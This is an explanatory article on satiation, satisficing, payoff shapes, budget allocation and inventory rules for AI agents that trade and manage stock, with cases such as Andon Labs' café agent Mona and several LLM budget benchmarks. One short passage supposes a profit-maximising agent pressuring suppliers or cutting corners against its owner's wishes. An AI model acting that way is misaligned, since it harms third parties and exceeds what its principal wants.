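# Satiation and sufficiency in AI agents that trade, allocate budgets and manage stock

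## What it means for an agent to have enough

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses among actions to bring something about. Some of the agents that now handle money are large language models that act through tools over many steps (LLM agents), placing orders, moving funds and writing to suppliers. Whoever builds one decides, on purpose or by default, whether it should always prefer more of what it is after or treat some amount as enough. In economics, *satiation* is the point beyond which more of something adds no value to the agent, or takes value away. The *level of enough* is a broader idea. It is the amount at which an agent should stop acquiring, regardless of who set it or why. An agent can have a level of enough without ever reaching satiation, and treating the two as the same causes much confusion.

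Suppose an AI agent runs a small shop that sells bread, coffee and tinned food. Each week the agent orders stock, divides a budget of $2,000 between stock, repairs and advertising, and invests any cash the shop does not currently need. A human owner pays for all this and keeps the profit. The owner is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

In mid-April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a similar shop, a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. Human baristas did the physical work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits,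 and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it so late that the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, though Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained the gap.

### Utility, marginal value and expected value

To define "enough" precisely, we need a way to write down what an agent wants. Economists use *utility*, a number assigned to each possible outcome. In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) assign the numbers so that one bundle of goods scores at least as high as another exactly when the person prefers it or is indifferent between the two. Utility in this sense is only a ranking and need not measure pleasure, so a piece of software can have such a ranking as easily as a person can.

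*Marginal value* is the value that one more unit adds. In *Principles of Economics*, the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall explains it with a man who buys tea. The sixth pound of tea in a year is worth 50 pence to him, the tenth 24 and the eleventh 21. Tea costs 24 pence a pound, so he buys ten pounds and stops. An eleventh pound would still do him some good, but less than the money would. If tea were free, he would use perhaps thirty pounds and stop there because more would do him no good. Only stopping at thirty is satiation, but someone who saw him buy ten pounds a year could easily think he was satiated.

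An agent has a satiation point if there is some bundle to which it prefers no other. This depends only on how the agent ranks bundles, whereas diminishing marginal utility also depends on the numbers used to represent the ranking. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of the number of pounds of tea it has, each pound adds less utility than the one before. Squaring all the utilities makes each pound add the same amount, yet the agent still makes the same choice between any two certain quantities of tea. Changing the numbers while preserving the ranking cannot create or remove a satiation point.

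The sizes start to matter once the agent takes risks. *Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the shop agent has $500 and can buy an investment with a 60% chance of gaining $100 and a 40% chance of losing $50. The expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50, or $40, so an agent that values every dollar equally should buy. If the shop needs the $500 for Friday's rent, losing $50 may do it far more than $50 worth of harm. The agent then has to calculate with utilities instead of dollars, and it may find that it should not buy.

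### What economists mean by non-satiation

Standard economic theory assumes that people are never satiated. This is a narrower assumption than the bottomless greed the theory has a reputation for believing in. Arrow and Debreu assume only that for any bundle a person might consume, some other possible bundle is better. Textbooks now mostly use *local non-satiation*, which the University of Pittsburgh lecture slides *First Welfare Theorem* (2018) define as follows: for every bundle x and every distance ε greater than zero, however small, there is a bundle within distance ε of x that the person prefers to x. This means that some small change is always an improvement, and a person with money left over can afford one if it is small enough.

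The assumption helps show that people spend all they have. Suppose a shopper has picked the best basket they can afford and still has $5. Under non-satiation, some other basket is better, though it may be very expensive. Arrow and Debreu also assume that any blend of the present basket with a better one is better than the present basket, however small the better one's share. If that share is small enough, the blend adds less than $5 to the cost. The shopper could therefore have afforded a better basket, which contradicts the assumption that they had already picked the best one. People can still save in this model, because it covers a person's entire economic life and treats the same good at a later date as a different good. Saving for next year counts as buying next year's goods.

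Summing this over everyone gives an accounting result that the theory relies on heavily. *The Role of the Assumptions for the Existence of a General Equilibrium* (2024) states that the value of everything people consume equals the value of all the stocks of goods, and that only goods with a price of zero can go unused.

The other main use of non-satiation is in the first welfare theorem, under which a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem fails without non-satiation, as a small example in the University of Pittsburgh slides shows. Person A's utility is always 7. Person B's utility is the amount of good 1 they hold multiplied by the amount of good 2. A starts with two units of good 1, B starts with two units of good 2, and both goods have a price of 1. They trade until each holds one unit of each good, which gives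 B a utility of 1. Supply equals demand, and both are doing as well as they can at these prices. But if A, who already has more than enough, gave B everything, B's utility would rise to 4 and A would lose nothing. This is a warning for shop agents, because an agent that attaches no value to more stock has no reason of its own to release the stock it already holds.

Under this assumption, people can still have enough of a particular good. The change that makes someone better off need not be more of the same thing, or more of anything; it could be less noise. A person can be full of bread and still want a slightly better coat. Marshall held that wants are endless in variety but each separate want has a limit. Arrow and Debreu note that they could weaken their own assumption to the claim that nobody reaches saturation with present technology and resources. A stronger version holds that more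 of any one good is always better. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, which gloss this version as "never get enough", it simplifies matters and reflects observed behaviour but is not necessary for a theory of rational choice.

Taken literally, even local nonsatiation must fail for a real shop. According to the University of Pittsburgh slides, it requires an unlimited range of possible bundles, because a limited range would contain a satiation point. A shop has finite shelves, so at least one way of filling them is best.

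### Four reasons to stop buying coffee

Suppose the shop agent orders 20 kilos of coffee and stops. It may have reached satiation. Any coffee beyond 20 kilos would go stale before anyone drank it, so another kilo would be worth nothing to the shop, or less than nothing if someone had to haul it away. The agent would turn down even a free sack.

The limit may also come from how the agent searched. Its instructions might have set a standard, say at least 15 kilos at under $9 a kilo, and the first offer to meet it happened to be for 20 kilos. Taking the first option that meets a set standard, instead of searching for the best one, is called *satisficing*, and the standard is called the *aspiration level*. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a man selling a house who regards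 $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. He would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon first points out that offers may arrive one at a time, so the man has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The rule only determines when he stops looking, and he can follow it while still valuing the extra $9,000.

Some philosophers doubt that satisficing is distinct from maximising. A chapter in *Satisficing and Maximizing* describes Hannah, who decides to take the first bid above $200,000 and accepts $205,000 on the first day. The chapter argues that a defender of maximising can account for her choice, since she can't wait for ever. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that the two are different. A careful maximiser stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by what it would be worth, no longer covers the cost of looking. A satisficer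 stops because the current option is good enough. Both may accept the same offer, but the maximiser needs probabilities and search costs, while the satisficer needs only a standard for what is good enough. Because the two rules need different inputs and will go wrong in different ways, anyone building an agent has largely enough reason to treat them as separate.

Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much one wants. A person whose aim in life is to be a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer with immoderate wants. A shop agent told to accept the first plan that doubles the owner's money every month is also satisficing, but that shouldn't reassure anyone, because its target is so high. An agent that compares every bakery in town to find the cheapest 20 loaves is maximising, even though it is only trying to buy 20 loaves.

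The agent may also have stopped at 20 kilos because the money ran out. A *constraint* limits which options are open to the agent, whatever it values. *Consumer Theory* (Levin and Milgrom, 2004) states the standard textbook problem on its first page: the consumer maximises utility u(x) subject to p · x ≤ w, which means that the cost of the goods cannot exceed the consumer's wealth. If w rises, a constrained agent buys more coffee, while a satiated one does not. Some constraints come from the agent itself. Schmidtz describes house-hunters who give themselves a month and a maximum price so that the search does not take over the rest of their lives. Simon counts limits on an agent's own computing capacity among its constraints, and Mona's over-ordering at the café may be an example. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs guessed that it happened because the record of old orders had dropped out of Mona's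 context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time.

Finally, the instruction may have been "order 20 kilos of coffee". Once the agent has placed the order, its task is over, whether or not a twenty-first kilo would be worth having. The owner may have asked for too little, so the shop could run out even though the agent did exactly what it was told.

### Whose wants, and what the money is for

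A shopkeeper buys coffee mainly to sell rather than drink. Marshall notes that traders buy according to the profit they expect, which in the long run depends on what consumers will pay, so the shop's satiation point for coffee comes from its customers. It is harder to say how much money is enough, because money can be exchanged for almost anything else, and a limit on each separate want does not imply a limit on the want for money. According to Marshall, the marginal value of money falls as a person grows richer (a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work through heavier rain than a clerk on £300), but it need not fall to zero.

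Whether an agent can have enough money depends largely on whether it treats money as an end or as a means. If its payoff is its bank balance, each extra dollar is worth as much as the one before, and its payoff gives it no reason to stop. If it wants money only for a $3,000 oven, it has no immediate use for the 3,001st dollar. But ovens break and prices rise, so even this agent may have a reason for instrumental accumulation, which means gathering resources because they help with some other goal.

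An agent and its principal can also differ in whether their wants have a limit. In Arrow and Debreu's model, firms maximise profit without limit, but the profit goes to the shareholders, and only they want anything. The shop's owner may well want unlimited profit, but that doesn't mean the owner wants unlimited napkins or an agent that treats each errand as open-ended. Schmidtz makes the same point about a single life. Someone who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible will settle for "good enough" in most of its parts, because perfecting one part takes effort away from the others. An unlimited overall aim is therefore compatible with limited tasks and will usually call for them.

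Mona seems to have bought too many gloves because it lacked a working figure for how many were enough and a reliable count of those already on order, not because it was greedy. Andon Labs had told the agent to run a profitable café, and an agent that pursued profit well, however insatiably, would have bought far fewer gloves. Capping the profit Mona sought would not have fixed either problem.

### Where "enough" could go

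The question is where in such an agent, if anywhere, "enough" should appear. A designer could write it into the payoff, so that profit above some figure adds nothing, or into the reward used to train the agent. It could also be an aspiration level in the search for suppliers, a quantity of bread to hold in stock, or a trading target for the spare cash. Or the owner could leave the agent's goal unchanged and impose outside limits, such as a spending cap. These options are not interchangeable. For example, Mona's $21,000 budget did not rule out the gloves, because they fitted within it.

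The argument for building in "enough" is that agents without it acquire too much. Surplus stock ties up cash and spoils. An agent that values the last dollar of profit as highly as the first also has a reason to keep pursuing profit after the easy gains run out, by pressuring suppliers or cutting corners in ways the owner would not. The agent's payoff doesn't account for the people these side effects harm.

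The drawback is that the agent gives up value by stopping. An agent that stops at a profit of $500 a week will miss out on more in a week when it could have made $800. Someone also has to choose the figure. If it is too low, the shop misses its targets, as the café did on the days without sandwiches, and a figure that was right in March may be wrong by July. Schmidtz's house-hunter, shocked to find a satisfactory house within five minutes, can conclude that the standard was too pessimistic and raise it, whereas an agent with a fixed standard would buy the house.

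## How payoff shape decides the division of a budget

The most direct way to build "enough" into an agent is through its payoff, the rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximize. The payoff's shape determines how the agent divides money between uses and whether it spends all of it. Suppose the shop's owner gives the agent $100 for the week to spend on advertising (x dollars) and repairs (y dollars). Any money left over goes back to the owner and, for now, adds nothing to the agent's payoff.

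### Five shapes

Take a single use of money, x, and a weight a for how much that use matters.

- A linear payoff is a·x. Every dollar adds the same amount, so the agent wants the next dollar exactly as much as the last.
- In a concave payoff, each further unit adds less than the one before. The standard example is logarithmic, a ln x, with a marginal value of a/x. The agent always wants the next dollar, but half as much at $20 as at $10.
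- A capped payoff is a·min(x, c). It rises in a straight line up to the cap c and is flat after it, so the agent is indifferent to any dollar beyond c.
- A threshold payoff is a if x is at least c, and 0 otherwise. The next dollar is worth nothing unless it gets the agent to c (which can make gambling attractive to an agent that is just short).
- A set-point payoff is −a(x − s)². It is highest at the target s and falls on both sides, so below s the agent wants another dollar and above s it would rather have one fewer.

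The capped, threshold and set-point payoffs all have a satiation point. The linear and logarithmic ones don't.

### Dividing $100

An agent has $100 to divide between advertising, which has a weight of 3, and repairs, which have a weight of 2. If it spends x dollars on advertising and y on repairs, the linear payoff 3x + 2y leads it to spend all $100 on advertising. With 3 ln x + 2 ln y, it spends $60 on advertising and $40 on repairs. With 3 min(x, 30) + 2 min(y, 40), it spends $30 on advertising and $40 on repairs, and spending the remaining $30 would not increase its payoff.

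Moving a dollar from repairs to advertising helps if the dollar adds more in advertising than it did in repairs. At the best division, no move in either direction helps. For smooth payoffs, this means that all uses that receive money must have the same marginal value, and a use that receives nothing must have a marginal value no higher than that. In the logarithmic case, the marginal values are 3/x and 2/y. Setting them equal gives 2x = 3y, and since x + y = 100, x is 60 and y is 40. In the linear case, the marginal values are 3 and 2 however much the agent spends, so it keeps moving dollars to advertising until repairs has none left.

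The same reasoning shows when an agent leaves money unspent. Let λ be the amount that one more dollar of budget would add to the payoff. If λ is above zero, the agent spends its whole budget, because any unspent money could still raise the payoff. The linear agent has a λ of 3, and the logarithmic agent has a λ of 3/60, or 0.05. Of the three agents, only the capped one has a λ that ever reaches zero. Its λ is 3 over the first $30 of budget, 2 over the next $40, and zero after that.

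The capped agent has no preference for returning the $30 either, since it scores 170 whether it returns the money or spends it on more posters. A designer who wants the money back has to add a tie-break, such as an instruction to return whatever the agent does not need. A set-point payoff with the same targets, −3(x − 30)² − 2(y − 40)², needs no tie-break, because spending the full $100 would lower the agent's score by 1,080 points even if it spread the excess in the least harmful way.

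A smaller budget brings out other differences:

| Payoff | With $100 | With $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $100 advertising | $60 advertising |
| Logarithmic | $60 advertising, $40 repairs | $36 advertising, $24 repairs |
| Capped at 30 and 40 | $30 advertising, $40 repairs, $30 left | $30 advertising, $30 repairs |
| Threshold at 30 and 40 | $30 advertising, $40 repairs, $30 left | $30 advertising, $30 left |
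| Set point at 30 and 40 | $30 advertising, $40 repairs, $30 left | $26 advertising, $34 repairs |

With $60, the threshold agent spends nothing on repairs, because $30 of repairs scores no better than none. This makes sense for an oven that can't bake until it is fully repaired, but much less sense for repainting walls, where a partly finished job is still worth something.

### Diminishing returns are not satiation

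The diminishing returns of a logarithmic payoff make an agent spread its money across different uses, but the agent never reaches a point where it has enough and stops spending. With a budget of $1 million, the logarithmic agent would spend $600,000 on advertising and $400,000 on repairs. The last dollar would add only 0.000005 to its payoff, but it would still spend that dollar rather than return it.

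A logarithmic agent will stop spending if unspent money is worth enough to it. Suppose each dollar returned to the owner adds 0.1 to the payoff. The agent then spends on each use until the marginal value there falls to 0.1, which means $30 on advertising, $20 on repairs and $50 back to the owner. It stops for the same reason as Marshall's tea buyer, for whom the next pound of tea isn't worth the price, although its behavior looks like that of an agent that has had enough.

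Putting a value on unspent money seems to deserve more attention than it gets as an alternative to a cap, because it lets spending adapt to changing conditions. If a street festival doubles the weight on advertising for a week, the logarithmic agent raises its advertising to $60 without anyone changing its settings, while the capped agent still stops at $30. But the capped agent's owner knows in advance the most it will spend, which may matter more if the owner doesn't trust the agent's estimates.

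### When one purchase depends on another

A weighted sum such as 3x + 2y treats advertising and repairs as perfect *substitutes*, meaning that a dollar of advertising always makes up for a dollar and a half of repairs, even when the shop has had no repairs. The agent therefore puts the whole budget into one item, and a small error in the weights can change which item that is. If the true weight on advertising were 1.9 instead of 3, the whole $100 would move to repairs, whereas the logarithmic agent would reduce advertising from $60 to about $49.

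Advertising and repairs might instead be *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Posters bring in customers, but the shop can't serve them if its oven doesn't work. In the extreme case the payoff is min(x/3, y/2), and the best division is again $60 and $40. From there, another dollar spent on advertising alone adds nothing. An observer might conclude that the shop has enough advertising, when in fact it has too few repairs for more advertising to help.

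Complements are a serious problem for any method that values purchases one at a time. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, studied LLM agents that pay for each call to an outside tool, such as a search engine or a financial database. They rejected standard budgeting formulas that add up the separate values of the calls, because a call is useful mainly for the information it gives to later calls. A cheap search that finds a company's registration number may be worthless unless the agent can still afford the database that uses it.

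### Budgets as ceilings and budgets as targets

So far, the agent has been allowed to spend up to $100 but not required to spend it all. People who manage budgets often treat the full amount as a target instead, especially when they lose any money they don't spend.

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) studies US federal agencies, which must commit most of their discretionary money by 30 September or return it to the Treasury. In the paper's model, an agency has one budget for two half-years. Spending x in a half-year is worth α·v(x), where v is concave and α is a random number that the agency learns only when that half-year begins (an influenza outbreak might raise it). The agency holds money back in the first half in case spending is worth more in the second. In the second half, it spends everything that remains, because returned money is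 worth nothing to it. Some of this spending is wasteful, which the paper defines as having a marginal value below the social cost of the money. The model therefore predicts that spending spikes and its quality falls at the end of the year, even if agencies are neither greedy nor careless.

They looked for the spike in 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7% of spending, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. A former procurement officer on the West Coast described getting a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when it was midnight in the East, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours before the year ended in his time zone.

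To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used government ratings of 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion. The ratings run from 0 to 10 and combine cost, timeliness and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. Of the money committed in the last week of the year, 48.7% went to projects rated below 4, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. The gap is much smaller if every project counts equally (10.6% against 5.7%), so a few very large, low-rated projects account for a lot of it. Depending on the controls, the odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times higher for last-week spending.

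The fall in quality comes from the officers' judgements, as the cost and schedule ratings did not differ significantly. Officers may have marked projects down because they remembered the September rush, but this is less likely because the gap was similar among officers who had been at their agency for three years or less.

The Department of Justice has special permission to carry unspent technology money into later years. It spent 3.4% of its technology money in the last week of the fiscal year, against 12.1% at other agencies, while its other spending spiked as usual. Its projects also showed no fall in quality, but only one of them began in the last week, so this is weak evidence. Liebman and Mahoney estimated from their model that with full carry-over, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13% and get the same value from the agency's spending. This works only if Congress doesn't subtract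 the carried-over money from the next budget, because otherwise the agency would go back to spending everything.

None of these agencies was satiated, but carry-over still seems to have removed most of the rush. For the shop, this suggests letting the agent keep its leftover $30 for next week and not treating the leftover as proof that $70 would have been enough. A cap on the payoff could also prevent the rush, but the owner would have to know the right cap for every use.

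### Curved payoffs for agents with several aims

Some AI researchers want to design learning methods that make agents spread their effort, as the logarithmic agent does. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, usually a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that relying on a single number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, and that agents should have explicitly separate objectives. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) made a similar case in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for systems that serve people with conflicting values. An agent with separate objectives still needs a way to choose between them when they conflict.

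In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) passed each objective's score through a concave function and added the results. Their preferred function is ln(x + 1) for positive scores and 1 − exp(−x) for negative ones. Each additional unit of gain counts for less than the one before, and each additional unit of loss counts for more, so the agent gives priority to whichever objective has the lowest score.

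In one of the small simulated worlds used to test this, an agent moved between a food source and a drink source, and collecting either used up some of the other. An agent with a linear payoff settled on a single resource to avoid the penalty for travelling, much as the linear shop agent puts everything into advertising. Agents with concave payoffs collected both.

The researchers then added gold, which did not run down. When gold was worth sixteen times as much as food, the agent with the logarithmic payoff spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it, which left it with slightly less food and drink. An agent whose payoff levelled off towards a limit spent 40. As gold became more valuable, that agent's visits first rose and then fell, because fewer trips gave it most of the available payoff. Whether this is desirable depends on how much gold the owner wanted.

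The main objection to concave aggregation is that someone must still choose the weights and the curvature. In the $100 example, with the weights still at 3 and 2, replacing the logarithm with the less curved √x raises advertising's share from $60 to $69, while the more curved −1/x lowers it to $55. Units can matter too. With ln(x + 1), advertising gets about $60 if money is measured in dollars but all $100 if it is measured in thousands of dollars, because the function is nearly straight close to zero.

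This problem shows up in Smith and colleagues' own results. They compared their concave function with an earlier method from Vamplew's group, which brings the safety score up to a threshold before pursuing the main task. The concave function did better during learning in three of four worlds. In the fourth, where the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner, the concave function averaged −10.3 and the threshold method averaged 10.8. Multiplying the safety score by ten raised the concave function's average to 10.9. Designers who use the concave function don't have to guess a threshold, but they seem to need to choose the scale well.

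A partial answer is to choose a division that does tolerably well under many possible weights, though someone still has to decide which objectives to include. EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* describes one such method, published by Thomas Weber in 2025, which ranks decisions by a worst-case ratio. If the shop's owner has a linear payoff but doesn't know the weights, a $50/$50 split guarantees at least half of what the best division would have achieved.

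### How language-model agents spend a budget

An LLM agent has no payoff formula that its owner can read, so researchers have to infer how it treats a budget from its behavior. In most tests so far, the budget is tool calls or computation, and in a few it is money.

Agents can exceed a budget even when they are told the limit. Liu and colleagues gave agents 765 tasks with a budget of 50 units each and tools costing between 5 and 50 units per call. Without information about costs, GPT-4.1 mini stayed within budget on 34.5% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 24.7%. When these small models could see prices and their spending so far, the shares rose to 67.2% and 87.6%. The researchers then added a planner that simulates the rest of the agent's plan before each purchase, divides each price by the chance that the call will work, and blocks the purchase if the total looks too high. This kept every task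 within budget. Blocking bad purchases also left money for better ones, which raised the share of tasks solved from 30.9% to 63.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 48.5% to 76.0% for GPT-5 nano.

Agents can also stop too early. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro make up to 100 web searches per question on a hard research benchmark. It made about 14 and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. It usually stopped because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck, so stopping early was mostly a mistake. Showing it the remaining budget after each step raised accuracy to 14.6%. With the same display and a limit of only 10 searches, accuracy was 12.8%, about the same as in the original 100-search setup, and the cost was 31% lower.

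An agent can also reach satiation in tool calls, where another call makes its answer worse. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the equal-marginal-value rule to these calls, which an agent can't split. The best policy is to make up to K calls, choosing those with the largest gains and leaving out any that do harm. On one set of factual tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it searched every time. Searching only where it helped, on 39% of the tasks, would have scored 0.94. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, it searched on 32% of tasks and scored 0.85, so it searched about the right amount but on the wrong tasks. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, searching made the answer worse in 32% of the cases where it already had a good one, and the model did not reliably identify those cases.

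Agents are also slow to recognise when further spending is hopeless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to estimate at each step how much more budget a task would need, or to declare it impossible. In all four test environments, every model underestimated this amount more often than it overestimated it. On tasks that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the computation on failed tasks, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

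One of those environments was a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space, which is close to the shop agent's job. Gemini's estimated range contained the true remaining cost about half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so only 17% of the time. For money, extrapolating from the average spending so far was often about as accurate as asking the model.

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) reports perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who plans to test an agent on an abstract version of its task. Agents saw a stream of 60 items of eight types and could claim only three types, earning a point each time a claimed type appeared. Three types were common and five were rare, so the best policy was to let each type pass once and claim it only if it came back. When the items were coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 made 4% of its claims the first time it saw a type, and GPT-5.6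 Sol made 24%. When the same sequences used maths problems, and claiming a type meant writing a reusable program for it, the figures were 99% and 100%.

The federal agencies saved too much early on and then rushed to spend it, whereas these models spent their budget on almost the first things they saw. Wang and Xu trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the ball game until its first-sight claims fell from 74% to 6%. The improvement carried over to coins in a chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to writing programs. So a shop agent that can say how to divide $100 sensibly may still spend the money on the first broken shelf it finds.

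## How much stock is enough

An agent that wants as much profit as possible still has to limit how much bread it buys. Inventory theory, the branch of operations research that deals with how much stock to hold, provides ways to calculate that limit. In its standard models, every extra dollar is worth as much as the last, so there is no satiation point for money, but there is still a sufficient stock level for each item.

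### A day's bread

The simplest model is the *newsvendor problem*, named after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning and can't sell them the next day. Suppose a shop buys loaves for $0.80, sells them for $2 and throws away any left at closing time. Demand averages 100 loaves a day with a standard deviation of 20, and follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

A loaf that sells earns $1.20, and a loaf that doesn't sell loses $0.80. The 100th loaf sells on half of all days, so it adds 0.5 × 1.20 − 0.5 × 0.80, or $0.20, to the average day's profit. The 120th sells on only 16% of days and loses $0.48 on average. The agent should keep adding loaves until the next one would just break even. At that point, the probability that the order covers the whole day's demand equals

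1.20 / (1.20 + 0.80) = 0.6.

This number is the *critical fraction*, the cost of missing a sale divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a leftover. A cumulative normal curve reaches 0.6 about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average, so the best order is about 105 loaves. With that order, the shop throws away about 11 loaves and makes about $105 a day.

The agent's average profit rises with order size to a peak at 105 loaves and falls beyond it, much like a set-point payoff. But nobody had to choose the set point, and it moves when conditions change. If the bakery raises its price to $1.40, the critical fraction drops to 0.3 and the best order to about 90, but an agent with "105 loaves" written into its payoff would keep buying 105.

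The calculation goes wrong when it leaves out a cost. Suppose the agent's books list the cost of a leftover loaf as $0.02 instead of $0.80, perhaps because unsold bread is valued at nearly what the shop paid for it. The critical fraction becomes 1.20/1.22, or 0.984, and the order rises to about 143. The shop now throws away 43 loaves a day and makes about $86, while the agent's books show a profit of about $119. If the leftover cost were zero, the fraction would be 1 and no order would be large enough, since there is always a small chance of one more customer. So an agent with ordinary wants can buy without limit just because its objective leaves out spoilage.

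Tied-up cash is probably the easiest cost to overlook. If the last dollar spent elsewhere in the shop returns $1.25, a loaf bought for $0.80 effectively costs the shop $1.00. The critical fraction falls to 0.5 and the order to 100. The measure of success can already include some costs. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which has models run a simulated vending machine for a year, scores them on their final bank balance, so money spent on unsold stock lowers the score.

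### Stock that keeps

A tin of tomatoes that doesn't sell this week can sell next week. If storing it costs $0.02 a week and a missed sale still loses $1.20, the critical fraction is again 0.984. So 143, which was a bad mistake for bread, is the right number of tins to have at the start of each week if new tins arrive as soon as the agent orders them. This number is called an *order-up-to level* because the agent buys enough to bring its stock back up to it. After the first week, that means replacing what it sold.

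Deliveries usually take time. If tins arrive two weeks after the order, the level has to cover three weeks of demand, because the next order won't arrive for three weeks. That is 300 tins on average, with a standard deviation of 20 × √3, or about 35. The level is then about 374. (This is exact if customers wait for missing tins at a cost to the shop of $1.20 a tin per week, and only an approximation if they go elsewhere.)

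The agent must compare this level with its *inventory position*, which *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) defines as the stock on hand plus the stock ordered but not yet received. Suppose demand is exactly 100 tins every week, with 174 tins on the shelf and 100 on the way. An agent that counts both orders 100 tins a week forever. An agent that counts only the shelf does this instead:

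| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tins on the shelf | 174 | 174 | 274 | 374 | 374 | 274 |
| Tins ordered | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Both agents treat the same amount of stock as enough and have the same payoff. But the second agent doesn't count tins that are already on the way, so it orders double for two weeks and then nothing for two weeks. This cycle starts again in week 7. On average, it holds 100 more tins than the first agent.

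Delivery fees change the rule again. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery. At $10.60 a delivery, the tins are cheapest to buy in batches of √(2 × 10.60 × 100 / 0.02), or about 326. At that size, the shop spends about $3.26 a week on delivery and the same on storage. Ordering 100 tins every week would cost nearly twice as much in total.

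The agent then follows an *(s,S) rule*, ordering enough to bring its inventory position up to S whenever it falls to s. The reorder point s must cover the 200 tins customers will buy while the shop waits for a delivery, plus a safety margin. One more tin in the margin costs $0.02 a week to store and saves $1.20 whenever the shop would otherwise have run out. With a batch every 3.26 weeks, the storage cost equals the expected saving when the chance of running out before a delivery is about 5%. This puts s at about 245 and S at about 571. An agent following this rule buys nothing for about three weeks and then buys 326 tins at once, so watching it for a day would reveal very little about how much stock it aims to hold.

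### How people order

People don't order what these formulas recommend, even when they know the costs, the prices and the odds of each level of demand. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (2000), Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon had business students order an item that sold for 12 francs and was worthless if unsold. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. When the item cost 3 francs, the best order was 225, and the students ordered about 177 on average. When it cost 9 francs, the best order was 75, and they ordered about 134. Both averages lie between the best order and the average demand of 150, a pattern researchers later called the *pull to centre*.

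The students' preferences don't easily explain this. Someone who hates waste would order too little of both items, and someone who hates running out would order too much of both. Schweitzer and Cachon thought it more likely that people start from average demand and adjust too little, or that they try to reduce the gap between their order and actual demand.

The same habit loses much more profit on the expensive item than on the cheap one. Ordering 177 of the cheap item instead of 225 gives up about 5% of the expected profit. Ordering 134 of the expensive item instead of 75 gives up more than 60%, and ordering 150 would leave no expected profit. A shop with thin margins can therefore accumulate ruinous amounts of stock because its buyer orders what usually sells.

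Orders already on the way cause a separate problem, which researchers study with the *beer game*. In this game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each orders from the next with a delay. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) describes the usual result, the *bullwhip effect*, in which a small, temporary change in customer demand causes large swings in orders further up the chain.

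Some of this is a reasonable response to uncertain demand, shortages or changing prices, so Croson and Donohue removed these causes in an experiment. Every player knew the distribution of customer demand, prices stayed constant, and nobody had to ration stock or order in batches. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts that the swings remained, partly because players didn't fully count what they had already ordered. In another experiment by Croson and Donohue, letting players share information about their stock reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

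### How language models order

Language models make the same mistakes, at least in laboratory versions of these problems. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested LLM agents on restocking tasks with uncertain demand, including a newsvendor problem and a beer game. The agents typically showed biases similar to people's, though the size of the bias varied by model.

The clearest evidence comes from *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), which gave three models newsvendor problems with an average demand of 150, as in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment. When demand followed a uniform or normal distribution, all three showed the pull to centre, with orders clustering around 150 even in the high-margin case where the best order was 225. With low margins, the models often ordered more than the average demand, although the best order was below it.

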